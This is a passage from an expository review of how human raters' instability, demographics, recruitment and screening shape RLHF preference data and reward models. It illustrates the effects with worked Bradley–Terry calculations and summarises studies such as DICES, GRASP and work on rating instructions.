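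Instability of this size can produce a lot of disagreement. Two raters with the same settled preference will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) if each independently departs from it 20% of the time, and 11% of the time if each departs from it 6% of the time. The raters in de Langis and colleagues' study of helpfulness disagreed about 38% of the time. Choosing between patients is a different task from choosing between chatbot answers, so this calculation shows only that instability could be a major cause of disagreement.

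Participants whose responses were less stable were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. With a single model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points. Some participants began to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them, which could mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what they believed. As Keswani and colleagues point out, a developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and learn from the second, but cannot tell them apart from the choices alone.

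Expertise does not guarantee stable ratings. In Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, experts scored business proposals and rescored some of them about three months later. Only 37.5% of the repeated scores were the same, while 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. This evidence is very limited because the study had nine experts and does not give the number of repeated scores, which could have been as few as eight based on the percentages.

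### What averaging can remove

One reply to these worries is that reward models already expect people to waver. Under a random-utility model, a rater compares the two responses' underlying scores plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next. The Bradley–Terry formula is a model of this kind. It predicts the most wavering when responses are close in quality, which is much what the kidney studies found. A developer can also give each rater $a$ a separate steadiness $\beta_a$:

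$$P_a(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_a(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

A rater who answers at random has a $\beta_a$ of zero, and that rater's choices then have no influence on the scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to better noise models but argue that many artifacts are systematic because they follow features such as wording. Their data contain examples of both noise and systematic shifts. On a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the average moved only from 48.2 to 49.3 because the individual changes almost canceled out. On the reactor prompts, 24% changed their scores by that much, and the average dropped from 79.6 to 64.7. Adding raters would not remove a shift that many of them share, although the shift might reflect a real difference between the prompts.

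Working conditions could also shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress changes what raters reward, perhaps making them favor responses that offer strong and immediate emotional validation. People who move between moderating disturbing material and ranking chatbot answers might carry the strain from one job to the other. Suppose 40% of ratings came from strained raters, who chose the more validating response 70% of the time, and the rest came from unstrained raters, who chose it half the time. The dataset would then favor validation 58% to 42%. Collecting more ratings would average out independent fluctuations around a normal state, but not a persistent shift in one direction.

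This proposal includes five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. There is some evidence that the circumstances of rating affect scores. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which used a slider like PRISM's, reports that scores varied with the order of responses and with how far into the session a rating came. These results do not show that stress biases a reward model.

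### What could carry a group's standards

Disagreement can pass a group's standards on to a reward model only if it persists when the same people answer again. Such disagreement can come from settled tastes or from a shared reading of a vague word such as "helpful". Stress could also bias the scores, but that bias would reflect the raters' working conditions rather than their standards.

Random answers mostly weaken the preference signal. Suppose 80% of raters with settled preferences favor Response A, but 30% of all ratings are coin tosses. A then wins 71% of comparisons. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90.

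Random answers can bias the result if one group gives more of them than another. If half the raters in a pool choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time, the two responses tie. If a third of the second group's ratings then become coin tosses, that group chooses B only 70% of the time, and A wins 55% of all comparisons. A pool whose makeup matches the population can therefore still favor people with firmer opinions.

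## Does the disagreement follow raters' demographic groups?

Disagreement partly follows demographic groups, which differ in how strictly they judge the safety of chatbot replies and AI-made images. But people in the same group disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with everyone else, and across several datasets, demographics explain only about 5% of the variation in strictness between raters. The gaps between groups can be wide when the content concerns a group directly, and small on everyday advice. Nearly all the evidence comes from safety ratings, not from the choices between two helpful responses that make up most preference data.

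### Many raters on the same conversations

Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses far more raters per item. Its items are conversations of at most five turns in which a person tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

DICES-350, the part of DICES with the most ratings per item, has 350 conversations. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged the last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 called just over 60% of replies safe and 33% unsafe, and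 were unsure about 6%. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, 24 questions, and 60 to 70 ratings per conversation from 173 raters in the United States and India.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how far groups can diverge. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so the majority label would have depended on which group rated it. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical.

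### Separating the group from the person

To find typical gaps, Homan and colleagues used multilevel modelling, which splits each rating into parts:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \text{average} + \text{group}_i + \text{rater}_i + \text{conversation}_j + \text{remainder}_{ij}.$$

Suppose rater $i$ gives conversation $j$ a 2 on a harm scale from 0 to 4. The overall average might be 1.0. The conversation is worse than most, which adds 1.1, and the rater belongs to a slightly strict group, which adds 0.2. This rater is more lenient than the group average, which subtracts 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 is specific to this rating.

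The model can separate these parts because each person rates many conversations and each conversation has many raters. A rater who gives higher scores than others on the same conversations is strict. If most members of a group are strict, the strictness they share is the group effect. The model also avoids the common error of treating one person's verdicts as independent evidence. DICES-350 has 36,400 verdicts from only 104 people, and a simple comparison of averages would count one strict person's 350 verdicts as if they came from 350 different people.

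Homan and colleagues applied the method to both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and 101,286 verdicts. Within a group, raters' strictness has a standard deviation of about 0.9 on the model's underlying scale. The gaps and percentages below follow from the published estimates for the model without interactions between traits.

| Stricter group | Compared with | Average gap | Chance that a random member of the stricter group is the stricter of the two |
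|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | White | 1.12 | 81% |
| White | East Asian | 0.64 | 69% |
| Gen Z | Gen X and older | 0.57 | 67% |
| Women | Men | 0.22 | 57% |
| Black | White | 0.13 | 54% |

The gaps between women and men and between Black and White raters are small enough that the true difference could be zero. The age gap is clearly real, yet it says little about any one person. If one Gen Z rater and one older rater were picked at random, the older one would be the stricter about a third of the time. (One passage of the paper has the direction of the age effect reversed, but the estimates and the discussion agree that younger raters are stricter.)

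The large gap for South Asian raters is harder to interpret. Many of them probably lived in India, and the model has no term for country, so the gap may reflect where people live or how the researchers recruited them there.

Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters mainly in combination with other traits. In their model with interactions, South Asian women are stricter than White raters and East Asian women are more lenient, with no clear effect of ethnicity alone. But that model's coefficient for ethnicity describes only the baseline case, men in the first round of data collection. The simpler model behind the table shows clear gaps for South Asian and East Asian raters. Some of the combined groups are also very small. One prominent result, about less educated Indigenous raters, comes from a category of ten people, and the odds ratio, estimated at 3.1, could plausibly be anywhere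 from 0.8 to 15.7.

Adding raters' demographics and the round of data collection to the model raised the share of variance it explains only slightly, from 58.8% to 60.4%. The rise could be small even if groups matter, because the earlier model already had a term for each rater, which absorbs whatever the rater's group contributes. A better test is whether the unexplained spread between raters shrinks once the model includes their groups.

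Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, ran this test on eight datasets, including DICES-990 and PRISM. These eight were the only ones among 1,062 candidate records that reported both raters' demographics and their country or nationality. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to the model improved its fit in six of the eight and reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25%. If that reduction came from a difference between two groups of equal size, a random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other group about 63% of the time.

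Accounting for cultural zone, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey, reduced the variance in strictness by 5.08% on average. In six datasets, it improved predictions even when the model already included demographics. Most of the variation in strictness therefore remains among people who share an age group, gender and ethnicity. Earlier work cited by Saakyan and colleagues similarly found that raters' individual behavior or moral values predicted safety labels better than demographics did.

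Small average gaps between groups can still change how particular items are labeled. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that labeling without regard to culture would label roughly 10% of items safe even though raters from at least one cultural region find them unsafe.

### Agreement inside and outside groups

Two groups could be equally strict on average and still object to different conversations. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore compare how much members of a group agree with one another and how much they agree with outsiders:

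$$\text{group association} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}.$$

Both quantities are versions of Krippendorff's alpha. A ratio of 1 means group membership makes no difference. To test whether a ratio could arise by chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratio.

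In DICES-350, neither age nor gender alone had a significant ratio. Latine raters had a ratio of 1.14, but only the ratio for White men, 1.26, remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. White men had an alpha of 0.218 with one another and 0.173 with everyone else. Given the dataset's overall mix of answers, those alphas correspond to agreeing about 59% and 57% of the time. There were only nine White men, and they agreed largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

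The absence of an age effect does not contradict the age gap in the multilevel analysis, which covered more conversations and measured something else. Young raters can be stricter on average and still disagree with each other about which replies are unsafe.

Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with one another much less than with raters outside the group. The category "Asian women" may be too broad, since Homan and colleagues found that the ratings of South Asian and East Asian women lean in opposite directions.

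Prabhakaran and colleagues found clearer patterns in D3, where 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media posts. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with outsiders was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, all significant after correction. But agreement was low even within the eight regions, where alpha was only 0.09 to 0.14, so people agreed only a little more with others from their region than with outsiders.

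### Are the gaps larger on judgment-heavy criteria?

The DICES data could be used to test directly whether group differences come from differing standards. On misinformation, raters judged whether a reply contains theories that are "demonstrably false or outdated", which is largely checkable, while the questions about unfair bias call for judgment. If group differences do come from differing standards, the gaps should be wider on bias than on misinformation. But the published analyses by Aroyo and colleagues and by Homan and colleagues use only the overall verdict, which counts a "yes" on misinformation the same as a "yes" on bias.

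Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had about 630 people rate roughly 1,000 AI-generated images for safety, each shown with its prompt. The raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. They disagreed with experts trained in safety policy most often on images reflecting social bias, and less often on sexual or violent images.

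This pattern is weak evidence about demographic groups. The experts had different training from the other raters, and the researchers did not know the experts' demographics. The researchers had also deliberately chosen images on which the experts were split or disagreed with the person who had submitted the image as unsafe. For 366 of the 1,000 images, none of the five experts had chosen "unsafe", so the selection of images produced some of the disagreement with the experts.

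Demographic groups also differed on violent images. Women flagged several that men and experts did not, and Black raters gave violent images high scores more often than other ethnic groups did. The study did not test whether these gaps are larger or smaller than those on bias. All three types of harm require judgment, so even a clear difference among them would not show how much groups disagree on criteria that can be checked.

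The same raters provide a cleaner comparison, because each of them rated both how harmful they found every image and how harmful others would find it. The second question is closer to a factual one, since a survey could answer it. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of this dataset, estimates the chance that a rater from one group gives a higher score than a rater from another, where 0.50 means no difference.

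| Comparison | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The gaps by gender and ethnicity narrow by more than half when the question is about harm to other people instead of harm to oneself. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), another analysis of the image ratings, every group gave higher average scores for harm to others, but the gap between White and Black raters narrowed because White raters' average rose more, by 0.34 points on the five-point scale compared with 0.14. Since the images and the raters were the same for both questions, this is the best evidence here that group gaps grow as a criterion becomes more personal. However, both questions were about harm, so the comparison doesn't include a plain matter of fact.

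Differences between groups also depend on the content and whom it targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) reports that toxicity ratings from members of the group a post is about differed significantly from outsiders' ratings, with the most disagreement on posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw and sometimes saw harm where members did not. Homan and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which raters' demographics were related to whether they flagged anti-Black posts but less so to how they judged vulgar posts or posts in African-American English.

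Demographic groups can also differ on a criterion without much disagreement overall. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) used demographics to predict ratings in several datasets. Raters agreed most on politeness (alpha of 0.44), but race strongly affected those ratings. Agreement was lower on the safety of chatbot replies (alpha of 0.24), yet the demographic signal was weak. So low agreement is not a reliable sign that the makeup of the rater pool matters.

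### Groups that hardly differ

Demographic groups gave very similar answers on everyday advice. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 dilemmas based on psychological questionnaires. In one, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit it to the team. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose between two courses of action, one of which displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness.

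Raters in the United States and England both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. Among sizable groups, the largest gap was between people aged 18 to 34, who chose it 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41% of the time. The pattern was similar for the other three traits.

This counts against the idea that demographic groups differ on every matter of judgment, and advice is closer than hate speech to what most users ask of a chatbot. But the percentages are averages over many dilemmas, so two groups could have the same average even if one favored empathy more than the other in half the dilemmas and less in the rest. The researchers also had a language model write some dilemmas to favor each side and others to be balanced, which pushes every group's average towards the middle. Most raters lived in the United States or England,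 so the study cannot show whether people in more distant cultures would agree.

### Country, recruitment and care

Some apparent group differences may come from how researchers recruited the raters. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the DICES-990 conversations, recruited 96 people in the United States and India through two separate pools. It measured how far apart two raters' answers were on average, with 0 for identical answers. Men's answers were further apart than women's, at 0.060 compared with 0.037, which looks like a gender difference.

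Much of the apparent gender difference comes from the Indian men in the second recruitment pool, which had only 12 Indian raters in total. In that pool, the distance was 0.123 for Indian men and 0.050 for Indian women. Among Americans in the first pool, it was 0.018 for men and 0.019 for women. The American raters in the second pool were also more than twice as far apart as those in the first, although the overall difference between the pools was not statistically significant.

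Nineteen people rated conversations in both rounds of this study, four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. In a group of ten or twenty raters, one or two people that inconsistent could noticeably lower the group's agreement.

Raters in a group could also appear to share a viewpoint because they worked more carefully than others. When Aroyo and colleagues removed low-quality raters from DICES-350, they dropped 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. They dropped between 17% and 21% of the raters in every ethnic group except Latine raters, of whom they dropped none. Latine raters also had the highest agreement among ethnic groups in Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis. They may share a view of what is unsafe, or they may have worked more carefully, and we cannot tell which from the agreement figures. However, Ghafouri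 and colleagues found that age, gender, education and politics were weak predictors of inconsistency in PluriHarms, so such differences in care may be specific to one recruitment drive.

The round of data collection also affected ratings. Homan and colleagues' first two rounds covered the same 990 conversations with mostly different raters. After adjustment for demographics, second-round ratings were more lenient by 0.16 on the scale used in the table above, not much less than the 0.22 gap between women and men.

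Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence to nationality because raters with more than one nationality may report whichever one earns higher pay on a crowdwork platform. None of the eight datasets they analyzed balances its raters by both cultural background and demographics, so it is hard to tell whether a group's ratings reflect its standards or the way researchers recruited its members.

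## How does a skewed rater pool become a skewed reward?

A reward model learns from its raters' pooled choices, so a group that supplies more of the ratings has more influence on the scores. This skews the reward only if the group judges differently from other people and makes up a different share of the pool than of the target population. Pooling causes a second problem even when the pool is perfectly representative, because comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Developers have published little about their raters since 2023, so outsiders can rarely tell how skewed a particular reward model is.

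### Pooling two groups

Suppose group A supplies a share $w$ of the ratings and group B supplies the rest. Members of group A prefer Response 1 with probability $p_A$, and members of group B prefer it with probability $p_B$. Response 1 then wins this share of its comparisons with Response 2:

$$P = w\,p_A + (1-w)\,p_B.$$

A standard reward model has no information about who made each choice, so training can only match the overall share. If $g$ is the gap between the two scores, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

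$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -P\log\sigma(g) - (1-P)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(g)-P$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(g)=P$, which gives

$$g = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

Suppose raters compare two pairs of answers to the paracetamol question. In the first pair, only Response 1 gives the correct dose, and 95% of each group prefer it. In the second pair, both doses are correct, but Response 1 is brief and Response 2 is chatty. In group A, 80% prefer the brief answer, compared with 30% in group B.

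| Group A's share of ratings | Reward gap, correct over wrong dose | Reward gap, brief over chatty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.94 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 2.94 | −0.20 |

The reward for the correct dose is the same in every pool, but the reward for style varies. The reward model scores the brief answer higher if group A supplies more than 40% of the ratings, and the chatty answer higher if group A supplies less.

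The skew is the difference between the pool's $P$ and the population's:

$$P_{\text{pool}} - P_{\text{population}} = (w_{\text{pool}} - w_{\text{population}})(p_A - p_B).$$

If group A makes up 80% of the pool but 50% of the target population, the brief answer wins 70% of comparisons when it should win 55%. The skew disappears if both groups prefer the brief answer at the same rate or if the pool matches the population, so a judgment-heavy criterion is necessary for this kind of bias but not sufficient. Groups can also differ on a checkable criterion if one makes more mistakes, but checking the facts would fix that. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, average answers to everyday dilemmas barely differed between groups, so a lopsided pool might do little harm there.

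The groups in this example are unusually far apart. Homan and colleagues picked the "lynching tree" conversation as an illustration, and even there Black and White raters differed by only 34 percentage points. If 60% of group A and 50% of group B preferred the brief answer, going from a balanced pool to one with 80% from group A would raise the reward gap only from 0.20 to 0.32.

Small reward gaps can matter in the last stage of training. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal language model multiplies the starting odds of writing one response instead of another by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the reward gap between the two responses and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by more than 20,000. Real training may stop far short of this optimum, but a 55–45 split among raters could still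 become a much more lopsided split in what the model writes.

### What a majority vote does

Some developers collect several ratings per pair and keep only the majority's choice, which exaggerates whatever lean the pool has. With group A at 80%, each rater prefers the brief answer with probability 0.70. If five randomly drawn raters judge each pair of this kind, the brief answer wins the vote with probability

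$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

Taking the majority vote of five raters raises the reward gap from 0.85 to about 1.64 in the skewed pool and from 0.20 to 0.38 in a balanced pool. The part of the gap that comes from the pool's makeup roughly doubles, from 0.65 to 1.26. Training on all five votes separately would avoid this increase. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest votes will often have a similar effect to a majority vote, because it is more likely to drop the votes of raters in the minority.

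Keeping one winner may also hide how many people would have been happy with another response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark three AI-written answers to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For instance, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, for Malaya, or 1963, for the larger federation.

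However, participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more acceptable answers. The 79% therefore reflects a lenient yes-or-no question and is not evidence of distinct viewpoints. A reward model can also give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, so the loss occurs mainly when developers reduce the votes to a single winner.

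### Rankings of many responses

With a single fixed pair, the Bradley–Terry loss favors the response most raters prefer (*Differential Voting*, 2026), but with three or more responses, the result can go against the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating the others.

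The best fit makes each response's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the responses that win most often get the highest scores.

Suppose there is also a rambling answer to the paracetamol question. Everyone in group A ranks the brief answer first, the chatty one second and the rambling one last. Everyone in group B ranks the chatty answer first, the rambling one second and the brief one last. The table shows each answer's average win rate against the other two.

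| Answer | Group A is 60% of the pool | Group A is 80% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60% | 80% |
| Chatty | 70% | 60% |
| Rambling | 20% | 10% |

In the first pool, 60% of raters prefer the brief answer to the chatty one, but the chatty one gets the highest reward because raters always prefer it to the rambling one. The brief answer gets the highest reward only if group A supplies more than two-thirds of the ratings. So if group A makes up 60% of the population but 80% of the pool, the skew changes which answer the reward model ranks first, even though group A is the majority in both.

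The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. Raters compare only a few responses per prompt, and training a neural network to change its score for one response also changes its scores for similar ones.

Sharing of this kind can produce worse errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how, when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank two nearly identical responses in the wrong order even though every voter prefers the same one. So the correct dose may be less safe from the pool's makeup than the table of two groups suggests, because that calculation fitted each pair separately.

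Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real reward models, using differences in raters' instructions instead of differences between groups. In Anthropic's public preference data, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models compared a safe and a harmful response to each jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so 3.7% of the time. Neither group of raters had been asked to compromise between the two goals, but a model trained on both sets fell in between, preferring the harmful response 25.1% of the time.

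### Strength of preference

A ranking by wins doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from hearing about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it helps by 3.2 units on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so its reward is 1.39 lower than the reward for leaving it out. The reward would be the same if the 20% gained 2,000 units.

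A representative pool would not solve this problem if 80% of the target population really had high incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone. The fitted reward does give that ranking if differences between raters act like independent random noise with the same spread for every response, but this condition fails when a whole group cares about one particular response. The researchers add that ignoring strong feelings is sometimes good, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

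Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. In their model, each response gives each person a utility, or benefit, between 0 and 1. Person $i$ chooses between responses $x$ and $y$ by a personal Bradley–Terry formula,

$$P_i(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(b\,(u_i(x)-u_i(y))\big),$$

where $b$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. At $b=5$, somebody picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time. The analysis covers one prompt, unlimited comparisons, and raters who are a random sample of the users, so none of the loss comes from a skewed pool.

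Distortion is the highest average utility that a language model could reach divided by the average utility it does reach, in the worst possible population. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $b=5$.

In a population close to this worst case, about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from Response A and nothing from any other response. The remaining 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the other responses. The first group chooses A 99% of the time, while the second group's preference is so weak that they still choose A 38% of the time. Every response, including A, therefore wins half its comparisons. People look indifferent in the data, although A's average utility is 0.20 and each other response's is 0.08. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025)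 uses a similar construction to show that pooled comparisons can look indifferent when one response is best on average.

RLHF and DPO can do worse than 2.5. At $b=5$, their worst case without a limit on drift is at most $D^2$, or about 6.4. With a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially in $b$. This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never writes. The fitted scores of two other responses then mostly reflect how each does against the popular one, and may rank the two wrongly. The limit keeps the language model from switching to the popular response, so it writes whichever of the other two scores higher, even if that one is far worse.

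That example needs a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be when the two match. All their figures are worst cases, so they do not measure how much utility real reward models lose. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves $D$ or better. Instead of using a single score, it searches for a language model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted model.

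More information about each rater could also help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons each user must make before the ranking by average utility can be recovered. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice takes and interpreting the times with a standard model from psychology, in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger.

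### Who developers' raters are

Most public information about developers' raters comes from a few early projects. OpenAI surveyed 21 of the labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and found that the group skewed White and American. The InstructGPT pool, two years later, was quite different. Of the 19 labelers who answered the survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. But these 19 were fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors, and each accounts for about 5 percentage points.

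Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) relied on about 30 regular workers. Roughly half came from the freelancing site Upwork and half from the US workforce of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays per task. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. This shows why $w$ has to be a share of ratings, not of people. If the two halves had differed as much as groups A and B, a headcount would have predicted a reward gap of 0.20, but the actual gap would have been at least 0.85.

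*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed what developers had published by August 2025 about six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Anthropic's 2022 labelers were all in the United States, and 68% were White. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed only that outside data-work platforms manage the workers. From GPT-4 onwards, OpenAI published nothing further about how it hired labelers. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not specify whether these include preference data. Chalkidis found no information about raters for Gemma or Qwen.

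Newer public datasets come with more information about their raters. NVIDIA gives the countries of its HelpSteer3-Preference raters, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. But detailed demographic data like PRISM's are rare in public preference datasets, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). Without such data, researchers cannot calculate $w$ or reweight the ratings to match a population.

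### Screening and instructions

Developers often test raters against gold labels, answers that they or their experts consider correct. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI mixed items with gold labels into the ordinary work and threw away data from low-quality workers. Ouyang and colleagues preferred applicants who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they also asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

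For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta required applicants to match its team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions about response quality. Chalkidis notes that this test may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, not those who compared responses. More recently, *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, used a pilot round with 100 gold-labeled samples to screen raters and kept only those who agreed sufficiently with experts.

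Screening applicants on judgment-heavy questions can change a rater pool's makeup without anyone intending it. Suppose applicants are evenly split between groups A and B, and the developers' tastes are closer to group A's. On each of 31 questions, a group A applicant matches the gold label 90% of the time and a group B applicant 80% of the time. If applicants need at least 27 matches to pass, 81% of group A passes but only 23% of group B, so the new pool is 78% group A. The reward gap for the brief answer rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

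There is little direct evidence of how much screening narrows a rater pool in practice. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of labelers from the same vendors without the screening test. These labelers also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. Screening therefore did not make the labelers noticeably more alike. But InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different tastes could prefer it, so this result is weak evidence about closer comparisons.

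Whether such screening is a mistake depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that gold labels suit raters whose job is to extend the designers' judgment. But they defeat the purpose if raters are supposed to represent the public, because the test removes people for disagreeing with the designers.

Filters applied after data collection can have the same effect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common methods for removing spammers, meaning raters who answer without doing the work, on relatively subjective tasks. These methods flag raters whose answers differ from everyone else's. But most spammers gave a mix of answers similar to that of honest raters, and their answers were often less random. Aggressive filtering therefore tended to remove honest raters with minority opinions, and the methods worked best when they removed only a few people.

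Better statistical methods can partly separate rater error from real disagreement between groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates each rater's competence while allowing groups to have different correct answers. In tests where the researchers knew how competent each rater was, the estimates had a 0.81 correlation with true competence, and the correlation was about the same for majority and minority raters. The method still recovered the minority's answers less accurately than the majority's because it had fewer ratings from minority raters.

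Instructions change $p_A$ and $p_B$ instead of $w$. If the guidelines tell everyone to prefer brief answers, both groups will choose them more often and the pool's makeup will matter less, but the reward will reflect the taste of whoever wrote the guidelines. The instructions for InstructGPT told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* instead instructed raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value, which preserves differences between groups and makes the choice of raters matter more.

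## What changes in a trained model when the raters change?

Training a model on a different group's ratings changes it, but in experiments so far the changes are mostly small. They may reflect how strictly the group uses the rating scale more than what it values. Audits of finished reward models find many biases but cannot trace them to raters.

To test whether a skewed pool of raters skews a model, researchers have to change the raters and keep the prompts, responses and training method the same. Few have done this, and the main experiments use DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preferences. These experiments show how raters affect a model's answers, but not what a separate reward model would learn from them.

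### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They recruited 1,095 people, split almost equally between the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 responses had about three raters each, and in 85.3% of cases the raters did not all give the same score.

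Every prompt was about gender, and some were openly hostile to women. A language model without safety filters wrote the responses and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. This material was likely to divide people by gender and politics more than everyday questions would.

The researchers then estimated the effect of each demographic trait while holding the others constant. They report the results as percentages, such as men rating responses "18% less toxic", but these are changes in odds. The last column below converts them into probabilities, showing how often the first group would agree with a description if the comparison group agreed half the time.

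| Group | Compared with | Description of the response | Odds ratio | Agreement, against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
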